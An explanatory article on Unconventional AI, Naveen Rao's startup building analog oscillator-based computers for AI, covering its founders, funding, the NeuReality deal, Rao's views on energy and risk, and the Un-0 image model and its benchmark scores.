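# Unconventional AI: Naveen Rao's attempt to build a new kind of computer for AI

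## The company, its founders and its money

Unconventional AI is a company in Mountain View, California, that is designing a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Naveen Rao, an engineer and neuroscientist who had already sold two AI companies, founded it in 2025 with Michael Carbin, Sara Achour and MeeLan Lee. Nearly all AI models today run on digital chips, which do arithmetic on stored numbers. Rao and his colleagues want to compute with the physical behaviour of analog circuits instead, and they hope to use about a thousandth of the energy.

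The company has so far released one model, Un-0, an image generator from June 2026. Un-0 uses oscillators, which are circuits whose signals repeat in a cycle. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) states that these oscillators exist only as a software simulation. The company had built no physical chip when it released Un-0, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture*. Four months later, Rao told Reuters that the first test chip existed and that a second was close to completion, in an interview published in KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* (2026).

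Engineers make test chips to find out whether their circuits behave as designed, and these chips can be a long way from a product. This one doesn't settle anything about energy either. EconoTimes' *Planned Unconventional AI Deal Would Add Israeli Team to Production Effort* (2026) pointed out on the day of Rao's interview that the company has not reported reaching its target. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel’s NeuReality* (2026) nevertheless describes the thousandfold saving as something the technology already delivers.

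### The computer that Rao wants to replace

A modern AI model is a very long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model, a computer runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means using the finished model to answer a prompt, without changing its parameters. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference with every request.

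Both jobs usually run on GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first built these chips to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks require this too. Bornstein, Appenzeller and Raghuram (2025), three partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, write in *Investing in Unconventional* that a typical training run for a leading model uses hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and that the clusters for inference are often as big or bigger.

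A GPU is a digital machine. Its circuits treat every voltage as either a 0 or a 1, a clock moves the calculation forward in steps, and numbers travel back and forth between memory and processor. Digital circuits are very reliable because a voltage that is slightly off still counts as the right bit. But multiplying two numbers means switching many transistors, which uses energy, and fetching the numbers from memory can use more energy than multiplying them.

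In analog computing, a physical quantity represents a number directly. A neural network spends most of its running time on longer versions of sums like w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. A digital chip fetches each w and each x, multiplies the pairs and adds the results. An analog circuit can apply a voltage x₁ across a component whose conductance is w₁, and by Ohm's law the current through it is w₁x₁. If the designer joins three such wires, the currents add where they meet, and the total current is the sum. But every stray fluctuation in a current becomes an error in the result, and no two components can be manufactured exactly alike.

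Unconventional AI wants to go beyond this example by using the way a circuit changes over time. Rao calls this a "dynamical systems" approach: simple elements act on one another by simple rules, and the state they end up in is the result. He and his investors use the word "substrate" for whatever physical medium carries out a computation. Digital transistors, coupled analog circuits and neurons are all substrates, which is where the company's comparisons with the brain come from. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025) inferred from the company's job postings that the planned chip would still include an ordinary central processor, combined with mixed-signal circuits, which handle analog and digital signals together.

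### Rao's career

Rao trained in electrical engineering, at Stanford according to The Next Web and at Duke according to other published biographies. He then took a PhD in neuroscience at Brown University. His training in both fields matters because his case for a new computer rests on a comparison between chips and brains.

In 2014 Rao co-founded Nervana Systems, which designed processors for deep learning, and in 2016 Intel bought it, reportedly for more than $400 million. Rao joined Intel and rose to lead its AI platforms group. Intel developed Nervana's work into two products, one for training and one for inference, and presented them in 2019. That December it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli company with competing chips, and in early 2020 it dropped the Nervana training chip in favour of Habana's. Rao left Intel the same year. Nervana's investors did well, but its technology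 never took a meaningful share of the market from GPUs. Nervana's chips were also digital, so we would have learned little about analog circuits even if they had succeeded.

His next company, MosaicML, made software for training and deploying large models. It had raised $33.7 million when Databricks, a data-software company, bought it in 2023 for $1.3 billion (SiliconANGLE reports $1.4 billion). Rao was head of AI at Databricks for about two years and left in September 2025 to start Unconventional AI.

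Rao has a strong record as a founder. He has twice recruited a technical team, picked a problem that large companies were about to care about, and sold the company at a high price. At MosaicML he also saw up close what customers spend on training and running models, which few chip designers have seen. But he has not yet brought a chip into wide use, and his larger success was in software.

### The other three founders

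Of the founders, Lee has the most direct experience of building this kind of hardware. The venture firm Lightspeed, which led the company's funding together with Andreessen Horowitz, says in *Investing In Unconventional AI* (2025) that she spent decades designing analog circuits at Google, Qualcomm and Intel. She is vice president of engineering, and Bornstein and colleagues describe her task as turning mixed-signal chip designs into real chips.

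Carbin, of MIT, and Achour, of Stanford, are academics who study how to program unusual machines. Their expertise is relevant to a company building an analog computer, which can't be programmed like a digital one. Software for a digital chip turns any program into a sequence of instructions from a fixed list, but a network of interacting analog circuits has no such list. Somebody has to work out which physical settings will make the circuits evolve towards the answer to a given problem, even though the components are noisy and slightly mismatched.

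Achour has worked on this for years. Her compiler Legno configures a programmable analog chip so that its circuits obey a given set of differential equations, while keeping the signals large enough to stand out from the noise and small enough for the hardware to handle. Carbin's early research dealt with programs that must give acceptable results on hardware that sometimes produces errors. He is better known for proposing, with Jonathan Frankle, the "lottery ticket hypothesis" that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that, trained alone from the same starting values, performs about as well. He also co-founded MosaicML with Rao.

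### The funding

*Sources* (Temkin, 2025), a TechCrunch report from October 2025, gave the first detailed account of the company's fundraising. It cited four people familiar with the talks, who said that Rao was seeking $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. Andreessen Horowitz had agreed to lead the round. Rao had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars and planned to start work immediately, collecting the rest in instalments.

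On 8 December 2025 the company announced that it had raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion in a seed round, a startup's first substantial funding. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led the round, and Sequoia, Lux Capital, DCVC and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos also took part. Rao invested $10 million of his own on the same terms. He called the sum a first instalment towards as much as $1 billion, according to Temkin (2025), in *Unconventional AI confirms its massive $475M seed round*. Reports of the company's finances in late October 2026 still listed only the seed round.

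A valuation of this sort is the price of one share in the latest sale multiplied by the number of shares, not an appraisal of what the company owns. Dunne, in *Unconventional AI becomes history's fastest unicorn with US$4.5B valuation in 2 months*, gives the $4.5 billion as a post-money figure, which includes the new cash. If so, the investors received about 10.6 per cent of the company for their $475 million and valued its four founders and research plan at about $4 billion before the investment.

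If the company will either succeed or end up worth nothing, an investor who paid that price and puts the chance of success at one in ten needs a success worth $45 billion to break even, and more once later funding rounds have diluted the stake. A sale at MosaicML's price would value the company at less than a third of the valuation these investors paid, so they cannot be hoping for a repeat of Rao's earlier exits. They need a company that takes a real share of the market from Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs. Bornstein and colleagues think that winning a place beside Nvidia's hardware and software requires a step change in performance. This may be part of the reason the company talks of a thousandfold gain, when a tenfold one would already be remarkable engineering.

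When the company raised its $475 million, Rao expected three years of research and five years to a product, he told Reuters. Over five years, that comes to $95 million a year. He planned to spend more of the money on repeated rounds of chip fabrication than on staff, according to TBPN Digest's *Naveen Rao's Unconventional AI raises $475M seed to build 1000x more efficient* (2025), and he was already in talks with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for most of the industry. In each round, the engineers finish a design, send it to the factory, wait months for the silicon, measure it and revise. Analog designers depend heavily on this cycle because the noise and mismatch that can ruin an analog calculation show up fully only in real components.

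Both lead investors published their reasons on the day of the announcement. They own part of the company and gain if others come to share their optimism, so their posts are best read as advocacy. Bornstein and colleagues argue that AI models are probabilistic and that training one means approximating a probability distribution. A GPU can represent a distribution only as a huge array of numbers, which they consider inefficient. An analog chip might represent it in the chip's own physics. Their argument is about efficiency, since GPUs already handle probability well enough to run every leading model, but the post doesn't calculate how much efficiency is lost. They describe the thousandfold saving as theoretically possible and acknowledge that analog computers have been hard to scale. They also name three approaches the team could take: oscillators, thermodynamics and spiking neurons. In December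 2025, the investors were therefore funding research whose direction was still open. Un-0, six months later, was the first public sign that the team was favouring oscillators.

Lightspeed points to the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while a single new GPU draws more than a kilowatt. It also argues, more practically, that AI workloads are unusually uniform. If most of the world's AI computing consists of a few operations, a machine that does only those could still serve a market large enough to justify years of research. That seems right, but the same uniformity helps everyone who designs specialised digital chips, including Nvidia. It is therefore a reason to expect better AI hardware in general, and a weaker reason to expect it from analog circuits.

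Two of the backers, Lux Capital and DCVC, also had personal grounds for confidence because they had invested in MosaicML. The price also partly reflects investor enthusiasm in the wider market. In April 2026, Flourish, another startup working on energy-efficient AI, was discussing a $2.5 billion valuation with investors including Lux Capital, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

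### From research group to seller of inference

Unconventional AI had fewer than 50 employees in June 2026. In October it agreed to buy NeuReality, an Israeli company that makes chips and software for inference. About 40 NeuReality employees are to join Unconventional AI, which has roughly the same number in California. Rao told Reuters that AI tools had sped up the research so much that the company needed people who had shipped products before.

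The companies did not disclose a price. Globes cites market estimates of $150 million to $200 million in cash and shares. That would equal between a third and two fifths of the seed round, though the part paid in shares would not use any of that cash. NeuReality had raised $105 million in total, and the estimated price is below the $220 million at which investors valued it in 2023. Rao had an interest on both sides of the deal, since he had served on NeuReality's board and was among its investors as early as 2020, at a valuation of $12 million. Both boards approved the agreement, and the companies aimed to complete it by the end of 2026.

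NeuReality has experience with the conventional equipment around an AI chip, such as network cards, processors and the software that manages inference. Unconventional AI will need all of this because it reportedly wants to provide computing rather than just sell chips. According to The Next Web, it would run systems of its own chips, and customers would send prompts and receive answers over an ordinary network connection.

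Many of Nvidia's rivals have failed because customers had to rewrite their software to use an unfamiliar chip. The plan avoids this problem, since customers who buy answers do not need to know what machine produced them. But the company has to finance and operate the machines itself. It also has to supply models that run on them, because a model trained for GPUs will not simply transfer to a network of oscillators. According to SiliconANGLE, the company intends to develop such models alongside the hardware. Customers will compare them with the best models running on GPUs, on quality as well as price, and few may want answers from a much weaker model, even if the answers are very cheap.

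## Rao's views on energy, scaling and risk

Rao's case for a new computer starts with his view that power will limit AI within a few years because the world cannot add supply fast enough. He is convinced that intelligence can run on far less energy because the human brain uses only about 20 watts. He attributes the difference to digital computers using numbers to simulate what physics could do directly.

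These claims depend on each other less than they seem to. Even if electricity stayed plentiful, a chip that used a thousandth of the energy would be very valuable because it would cut the cost of every answer. And if electricity did run short, analog circuits might not help.

### Will electricity limit AI?

"AI scaling is hard because of energy," Rao said in June 2026 when his company released Un-0. He expected power to be the fundamental limit within the next few years, according to The Next Web. In a December 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest, he had predicted an energy crisis in three to four years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. His own product was due five years after that interview, which would be one to two years after the crisis began.

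Others have given even earlier dates. The World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025) cited researchers and governments who expected that demand could outstrip supply within two to three years.

Forecasts like these have a poor record, though. The energy analyst Amory Lovins likes to recall that in 1999 the US coal industry expected information technology to need half the country's electricity by 2020 (McKibben, *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*). Data centres were using about 4 per cent of US power in December 2025, according to the summary of Rao's conversation with one of his investors (Rao and Bornstein, 2025, *The 80-Year Bet*). An April commentary in Fortune (2025) predicts that efficiency will again hold down energy use as companies move to smaller, cheaper models built for particular tasks. Some coverage of Un-0 repeated an old International Energy Agency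 projection that data centres would pass 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of 2026.

The agency now expects them to reach about that level in 2030. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, Enlit World reported in April 2026. The agency's November 2026 projection shows this doubling under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the extra demand is less than 2 per cent of today's output and does not amount to a global shortage.

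But electricity has to reach a particular building by a particular date. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the agency had found that slow grid connections and scarce power equipment are holding back growth, and that the projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support. So Rao is right that many developers will not get the power they want when they want it. But chip packaging and memory are also in short supply, and more electricity would not relieve those shortages.

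### Better algorithms and total demand

Improvements in software challenge Rao's case more than new power stations do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers would need a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability after one year, and 1/1,296 of it after four. Better algorithms would then have delivered the thousandfold gain that Unconventional AI hopes to reach in five years, and on GPUs that customers already own. Four years is a long time to extend such a trend, but even half of it would matter to anyone planning a chip for 2030.

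So why does electricity use keep rising? The energy that AI consumes is roughly a product of three numbers:

energy = answers × operations per answer × energy per operation

Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for an answer of a given quality. Developers then use much of the saving for larger models and longer reasoning, and lower prices bring in more users and new uses. Economists call this a rebound effect, and it can cancel a saving entirely. The essay *Like rocks, like water* compares this pattern to mechanised energy, much of which now powers activities that did not exist in their current form before it, such as modern transport and computing.

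A rebound in energy use would do little damage to Rao's business case. Laffaz's *Unconventional AI secures $475 million seed funding at $4.5 billion valuation* quotes his complaint that the industry can't scale "beyond a certain number of inferences per unit time". If the power supply is fixed, a chip that needs a thousandth of the energy per inference allows a thousand times as many inferences. That would be very valuable to customers, but total consumption might not fall at all, so it would not necessarily relieve the grid.

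Gains from hardware and algorithms also multiply, because the energy used per answer is the number of operations times the energy per operation. If algorithms cut the operations a thousandfold and a new chip cut the energy per operation a thousandfold, each answer would use a millionth of the energy. This is the best reply to the claim that better software makes better chips unnecessary.

It assumes that the same algorithms work on both machines. Many recent improvements apply to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, and to the way GPUs run it. A network of oscillators could probably still benefit from better training data, but Unconventional AI might have to rediscover much of the rest. If the sixfold trend held, each year spent catching up would put the company another factor of six behind its competitors.

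### Can the supply of electricity keep up?

In a December 2025 interview with The Register, excerpted in Briefly's *Unconventional AI scores $475M to tackle AI's energy problem*, Rao said the world can't produce "that much more energy" over the following decade. In early 2026, in Sourcery's *Brain-Inspired AI Chips*, he asked where anyone would find the power for a trillion dollars of GPUs and said of the industry's plans, "None of this is physically realizable."

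By a rough calculation, Rao's trillion dollars of GPUs would need less power than the growth in data-centre demand that the International Energy Agency already expects by 2030. If a GPU costs $40,000 and draws a kilowatt, a trillion dollars buys 25 million of them, which together draw 25 gigawatts, or perhaps 40 with cooling and other equipment. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. The agency's figure for 2030 works out at about 114 gigawatts, an increase of 59.

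They would be much harder to fit into one country over a shorter period. The United States wants to connect 50 gigawatts of AI data centres within three years, but its grid can realistically support about half of that, according to Radical Ventures' *From our latest Radical Talks episode with Varun Sivaram*. Sivaram, who runs Emerald AI, a company working on this problem, thinks the answer is to change how data centres and the grid work together. A grid has to be large enough for its busiest hours, so a data centre that can cut its demand during those hours is easier to accommodate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the engineer Casey Handmer discussed a more radical option, 50,000-acre solar-powered data centres with batteries instead of a grid connection.

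Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told a conference in December 2025 that his company would draw on varied energy sources and use power as efficiently as possible. But he also gave Rao some support, saying that some kinds of generation can't handle the sudden spike in demand when a large training job starts (Fortune, 2025). Annual totals of electricity use don't show these spikes.

Rao's doubts about supply over three years look reasonable for the busiest regions. His ten-year claim is much harder to defend, because ten years is enough time to build most kinds of power station and many transmission lines. US utilities already plan to spend nearly $1.5 trillion on infrastructure by 2030.

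### What the brain does with 20 watts

Rao told Sourcery that there is "nothing magical" about thinking at 20 watts, and that it is "a bit embarrassing" for computers to need megawatts. His colleague Sriram Krishnamoorthy used the phrase "biology's existence proof" in *The next substrate for intelligence*, slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference. Biology does prove that a physical object can be intelligent on 20 watts, but not that a silicon chip can be. Rao accepts that biology "is built out of very different stuff", and says the company chose silicon because it can manufacture it.

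The size of the gap is also hard to determine. A megawatt is 50,000 times the power of a brain. In lecture slides from 2026, John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford, gives a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 for a data centre, which implies 20 to 200 kilowatts. These figures differ so much because a data centre serves many people at once, and there is no agreed amount of machinery that corresponds to one person.

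The world's eight billion human brains, at 20 watts each, draw 160 gigawatts. Data centres worldwide averaged 55 gigawatts in 2025, about a third as much, and that includes video, banking and web search as well as AI. The 114 gigawatts projected for 2030 is still less than the brains use. This comparison shows that Rao's "megawatts" are not the power needed to run a single mind. It doesn't show whether brains or data centres are more efficient, since nobody knows how to measure the thinking done by either.

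Comparing the energy a machine and a person use on the same task is more useful. Suppose a server with eight GPUs draws 10 kilowatts and generates text for 200 people at once, at a thousand words a minute for each. Each person's share of the power is 50 watts, so a thousand words take about 0.8 watt-hours. A person who takes an hour to write a thousand words uses 20 watt-hours in the brain alone. These numbers are illustrative, and the human's thousand words may be better, but for routine text the digital machine may already use less energy.

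The brain's advantage is clearer in how few examples it needs to learn. Hennessy's slides suggest that a top human chess player learns over years from perhaps 10,000 games, while a computer learns in hours or days from millions. The essay *Brain Efficiency* treats energy, speed, physical size and use of data as separate measures. Rao compares only energy use, and a chip that matched the brain on that measure could still need millions of games to learn chess.

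I would therefore take the 20 watts as a good reason to look for better hardware.

 It is a poor guide to how much any particular chip can save.

### Simulating with numbers

"Natural learning systems never used numerics," Rao told The Register. They rely on the physics of what they are made of, and he believes silicon can do the same. Years earlier, while at Intel, he said in Voices in AI's *Episode 79* that a processor uses only one part of what a transistor can do.

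The same conversation includes the three-body problem as an illustration. A short formula gives the paths of two bodies acting on each other, but there is no such general formula for three, so a computer has to calculate their positions one small step at a time. The bodies themselves simply move, with no calculation. Sourcery calls the company's planned circuits a "silicon wind tunnel". Engineers can compute the flow of air over a wing with an enormous amount of arithmetic, or they can blow air over a model and measure the result.

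The analogy fits language models poorly because a wind tunnel already contains the physical process that the engineer wants to study, while a language model has no natural physics. It is mathematics designed for digital machines, and forcing an analog circuit to imitate it could waste much of the energy that the circuit was supposed to save.

Krishnamoorthy's slides contain the company's reply under the heading "Hardware lottery". Researchers use matrix multiplication, the large sums of products central to neural networks, because current chips do it well, and chipmakers then optimise for it because researchers use it. Today's models may therefore be the ones that suit GPUs, and equally capable models might suit other machines. This is plausible, but somebody has to find those models, and Un-0 is the company's first public attempt to do so.

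How much energy a brain-inspired chip saves depends on what it is compared with. Another such chip, BrainScaleS-2, has physical circuits that behave like neurons and exchange brief pulses. When researchers trained a network on it to play the video game *Pong*, it used a thousandth of the energy that an ordinary processor needed to simulate the same network, according to Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better*. That supports Rao's claim that simulating physics is wasteful. But a customer who wants a *Pong* player would run a conventional network on a GPU instead of simulating those circuits. Science News rightly treats the comparison with a conventional network as the real test.

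BrainScaleS-2 came out of the Human Brain Project, a European effort to model the brain in a computer. Rao had criticised the project while at Intel, arguing that a tiny error in one parameter of such a complex system could have huge consequences. Analog chips have many tiny errors, so his objection could also apply to his own machine. He told Voices in AI that neurons and transistors both do useful work within certain bounds, so he would presumably answer that the designer's job is to keep a system within them.

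### Language models and general intelligence

Rao has long thought that the industry concentrates too heavily on one kind of model. While at Databricks, he said on an a16z podcast that the focus on transformers was "a bit of an over over rotation", at least for the time being, and that the next step would have to be some modification of them. He also saw that chipmakers could build faster, less flexible chips once everyone used the same design. His current company has given up that advantage. According to TBPN Digest, he wants the company to match the quality of a future model such as "GPT-8" without committing to the transformer.

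Language models have since gone further than many of their critics expected. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old mathematical question, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month. The result makes it harder to argue that AI needs a new kind of computer to become more capable, though it doesn't refute Rao, who had predicted modifications rather than a dead end. It also doesn't affect the argument from energy.

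In their December 2025 conversation, Rao and Bornstein also discussed the physics of causality and what it might mean for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Rao told Sourcery that every physical thing has dynamics and time, which computing has not used. In an analog circuit, each state physically brings about the next, whereas a digital program has to represent time with numbers. But the circuit would understand cause and effect no better than a sufficiently accurate digital simulation of it, because both would give the same answers. The circuit's only advantage would be speed or lower energy use.

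In the Voices in AI interview, Rao defined an intelligent system as one that can find the structure in data, and said this could happen on any substrate. He thinks a mind emerges when such a system adapts to the world. Asked whether a computer could have one, he replied, "Absolutely, yes." He said the same of plants and beehives, though not of the sun. A definition that includes plants is very broad, and it is little help in judging whether a machine feels anything or how close AGI might be.

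The interviewer, Byron Reese, asked whether it would be wrong to build machines that experience the world and program them to clean toilets. Rao thought the question attributed human wants to beings that might not have them, and argued that a bird is not a slave just because it has to fly for its food. One could object that an engineer would choose the machine's desires for the engineer's own benefit, while nobody designed the bird to want what an owner wants.

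### Catastrophic risk, open models and regulation

Rao made his known statements on catastrophic risk before he founded Unconventional AI. After Databricks bought MosaicML in 2023, he appeared at a conference with Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi. He said that cost alone would prevent any existential risk for a long time, and that people should focus on real threats such as disinformation and robot safety, according to Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak*. He was also rude about many of the people making predictions about AI. A Sunday Times podcast episode recorded after the sale lists "the fallacy of AI doomerism" among his topics.

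The cost argument is partly right. If only a few companies can afford to build the most powerful systems, governments have fewer developers to watch, and a lone criminal cannot train one. But high costs do not stop the companies that can pay them, and people who worry about extinction mostly worry about those companies. Running a finished model can also be very cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168. The model had its safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and had some extra access through a setup error. A break-in is also far less serious than an existential catastrophe, but cost did not prevent a serious attack. On Rao's own reasoning, a company trying to make AI a thousand times cheaper to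 run would be weakening the barrier he was counting on.

He has also defended open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The notes to Lightspeed's *Generative Now*, from his time at Databricks, call open source "the key to safety". Newcomer reported that, in their joint appearance, he and Ghodsi defended open models built for particular tasks. The discussion also included the argument that researchers need open models to find out how AI works.

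Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz made the fuller case for open source in a statement to the US Senate. He compares it to peer review, because thousands of people examine the code and so find and fix its flaws sooner. The comparison is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software, because a programmer can spot a mistake by reading code, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release also cannot recall the copies. Outside researchers do learn things from open models that they could not learn through a company's website, so the disagreement is over whether that knowledge justifies the loss of control. The answer probably changes as models become more capable.

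Rao's position on regulation is less clear. He discussed it in December 2023 in Foundation Capital's *How to Shape the Future of AI*, but the outline lists the subject without giving his view. Published accounts of his 2026 interviews cover energy, chips and the business, and include no statement from him on catastrophic risk, open models or regulation.

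## Un-0: generating images with simulated oscillators

Un-0, which Unconventional AI released on 25 June 2026, generates small pictures from a category such as "daisy" or "volcano". Most of what the model has learned is how strongly each of its simulated oscillators pulls on each of the others, so it tests whether AI can work with components that the company might one day build as circuits. For now, Un-0 runs entirely as software on digital chips.

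### How coupled oscillators compute

Unconventional AI introduces the idea with two metronomes on one table. Each arm swings at its own rate, and its position in the swing, expressed as an angle, is called its phase. Each metronome shakes the table slightly, which nudges the other. Depending on how strong these nudges are, the two may drift independently, synchronize, or end up swinging in opposite directions.

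The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto published the standard equation for this behaviour in 1975. For a group of N oscillators, it reads:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, and dθᵢ/dt is how fast that phase changes. The natural frequency ωᵢ is how fast oscillator i would turn on its own. The coupling Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i, and Σⱼ adds up the pulls from all N oscillators. Kuramoto gave every pair the same coupling, but Un-0 has a different one for each pair and in each direction.

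The sine makes the pull depend on the gap between two phases. The pull is zero when the oscillators are in step, strongest when they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and zero again when they are exactly opposite. A positive coupling draws two phases together, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite phases.

Suppose that oscillator 2 naturally turns faster than oscillator 1 by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second, and that each pulls on the other with strength K. If φ is the gap θ₂ − θ₁, subtracting one oscillator's equation from the other's gives:

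dφ/dt = 1 − 2K sin φ

The 1 is the natural drift, and the 2 appears because the coupling both slows the faster oscillator and speeds up the slower one. With K = 1, the gap stops changing when sin φ = ½, at 30 degrees. If a small disturbance changes the gap, it grows or shrinks back to 30 degrees. With K = 0.25, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 sin φ, which never falls below 0.5. The gap therefore keeps growing, and the faster oscillator gains a full cycle on the slower one about every 7.3 seconds, versus 6.3 seconds without coupling. The pair can lock only if K is at least 0.5.

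This is a very small example of analog computing. When the two oscillators lock, the gap between them is the angle whose sine is 1/(2K). Real metronomes would settle at that angle just by swinging, and anyone could get the answer by measuring the gap. A pair of oscillators can't compute much else. Thousands of them, with millions of separate couplings, can form far more complicated patterns. No simple formula gives the couplings that will produce a picture of a daisy, so Unconventional AI has to find them by training.

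Kuramoto's equation is popular partly because it describes many different systems. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) lists flashing fireflies, chirping crickets, power grids, neurons and superconducting circuits. That generality is useful to a company that has not yet settled on a finished chip. But the equation's plain sine is a special case, and the pull between real oscillators can follow a more complicated curve. Couplings that work in Un-0's simulation might therefore need adjusting on a physical device.

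Unconventional AI gives two reasons for choosing oscillators. One is that neuroscientists have long suspected that rhythms in the brain help to combine separate features into one perception and to control which regions communicate. The other, which the company emphasizes more, is that oscillators are simple circuits that ordinary chip-making methods can produce. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that chipmakers already make them in huge numbers, because every conventional processor uses them to time its operations.

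### From random phases to a picture

Un-0 begins by giving every oscillator a random phase, and different starting phases produce different images of a daisy. The phases then change according to Kuramoto's equation, using the natural frequencies and couplings the model learned in training.

A second group of oscillators steers the main group toward an image of the chosen class. The couplings from the second group to the main group depend on the class, while those within the main group stay the same for every class. The main group does not influence the second, so the developing image cannot disturb the signal guiding it. The company compresses the class couplings into products of much smaller matrices, which add little to the size of the model.

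After a set time, the program stops and records the phases. The model card, Unconventional AI's *Un-0*, calls them "image latent phases", meaning they contain the image in a form nobody could recognise. A decoder, a small conventional neural network, turns them into pixels. Individual oscillators do not correspond to pixels. The smallest version of Un-0 has 1,024 oscillators and draws images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so its decoder produces 3,072 numbers from 1,024 phases.

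On a physical chip, the middle part of this process would simply happen. In the simulation, a digital computer has to calculate it in small steps, as with the three-body problem. A standard identity for the sine of a difference turns the sum in Kuramoto's equation into:

cos θᵢ × Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin θⱼ − sin θᵢ × Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ cos θⱼ

Each of these two sums over all the oscillators is a matrix multiplication. So Un-0 currently depends on the operation Rao wants to get away from, and must repeat it at every step.

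### Training on finished images

During training, the program generates images, compares them with real ones and adjusts the model so that the next images will match them more closely. The couplings are parameters, just as weights are, so this is closer to the usual practice of optimising a model's weights than Deutscher's contrast between the two suggests.

The more important difference is that the training scores only the finished images, so the oscillators can reach them by any route. There is no obvious way to prescribe a route, because nobody knows what the 4,096 phases should look like halfway through generating a daisy. Nor is there one correct final image for a given random start, since any convincing daisy will do. The training therefore needs a measure of how well the generated images resemble real ones in general, which is more complicated than checking each output against a known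 answer.

Diffusion models, the most widely used kind of image generator, do have known answers for their intermediate steps. Their developers add a known amount of random noise to a real photograph and train a network to remove it. They do this at every level of noise, from slight graininess to pure static. To make a new image, the trained model starts from static and removes the noise a little at a time. As *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* explains, the network learns each refinement step separately, and the model runs the steps in sequence only when it generates an image.

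This makes diffusion models easier to train. A model can take hundreds of steps to make an image, but developers don't have to train it on all of them together. Un-0 lacks this advantage, because determining whether a coupling should be slightly stronger requires tracing its effect through the whole simulated evolution and then through the decoder.

In return, Un-0 may be a better match for a physical machine. A diffusion network normally receives the current noise level as an input and behaves differently at each stage. Un-0's oscillators keep the same couplings from start to finish, so a chip could set them once and let the circuit run until it was time to read the phases. An engineer also can't easily force a circuit along a prescribed path, because its physics determines the path. It is much more natural to let the circuit run and train its settings so that it ends in a useful state.

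The two approaches can also overlap. In some diffusion models built from Kuramoto oscillators, synchronisation gradually erases the image, and the model learns to reverse the process.

### The models and their scores

According to Deutscher, there are six Un-0 models, with between 1,024 and 16,384 oscillators. Her article once calls the series "Un-1", but this appears to be a slip, as there is no sign of a separate model with that name. Unconventional AI trained the models on two standard collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as ships and horses, at 32 by 32 pixels. The version of ImageNet it used has a thousand classes at 64 by 64 pixels. The company published the weights and its code for training and evaluation, so outsiders can check the scores.

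Those scores use the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. To calculate it, researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and record the values of 2,048 features for each image. They then compare the two sets of values. For a single feature, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the calculation would be:

FID = (μ_real − μ_generated)² + (σ_real − σ_generated)²

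If the feature averaged 5 in real images with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 in generated images with a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. The full version handles all the features at once and accounts for how they vary together. A lower score is better. A generator that drew the same perfect daisy every time would score badly, because its images would vary too little.

FID only approximates how people judge images. Karras (2024) notes that features from a newer network, DINOv2, match human preferences much better than Inception's do. FID scores also can't be compared across datasets or image sizes.

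*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for three of the models. The scores are clean-FID, a version of FID that standardises how images are resized. The number of couplings is the square of the number of oscillators.

| Oscillators | Couplings (millions) | All parameters (millions) | Decoder parameters (millions) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
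| 1,024 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 0.16 | 11.16 |
| 2,048 | 4.19 | 4.94 | 0.58 | 9.38 |
| 4,096 | 16.78 | 19.43 | 2.33 | 8.86 |

Bigger networks did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 oscillators lowered the FID by 1.78, and doubling again lowered it by only 0.52, although each doubling made the model almost four times as large. Three results are too few to establish a trend. The decoder also grew with the number of oscillators, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

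The best FID on ImageNet is 6.74, from a model with 322 million parameters. This is presumably the model with 16,384 oscillators, whose 268 million couplings would make up about five sixths of its parameters.

### How much do the oscillators contribute?

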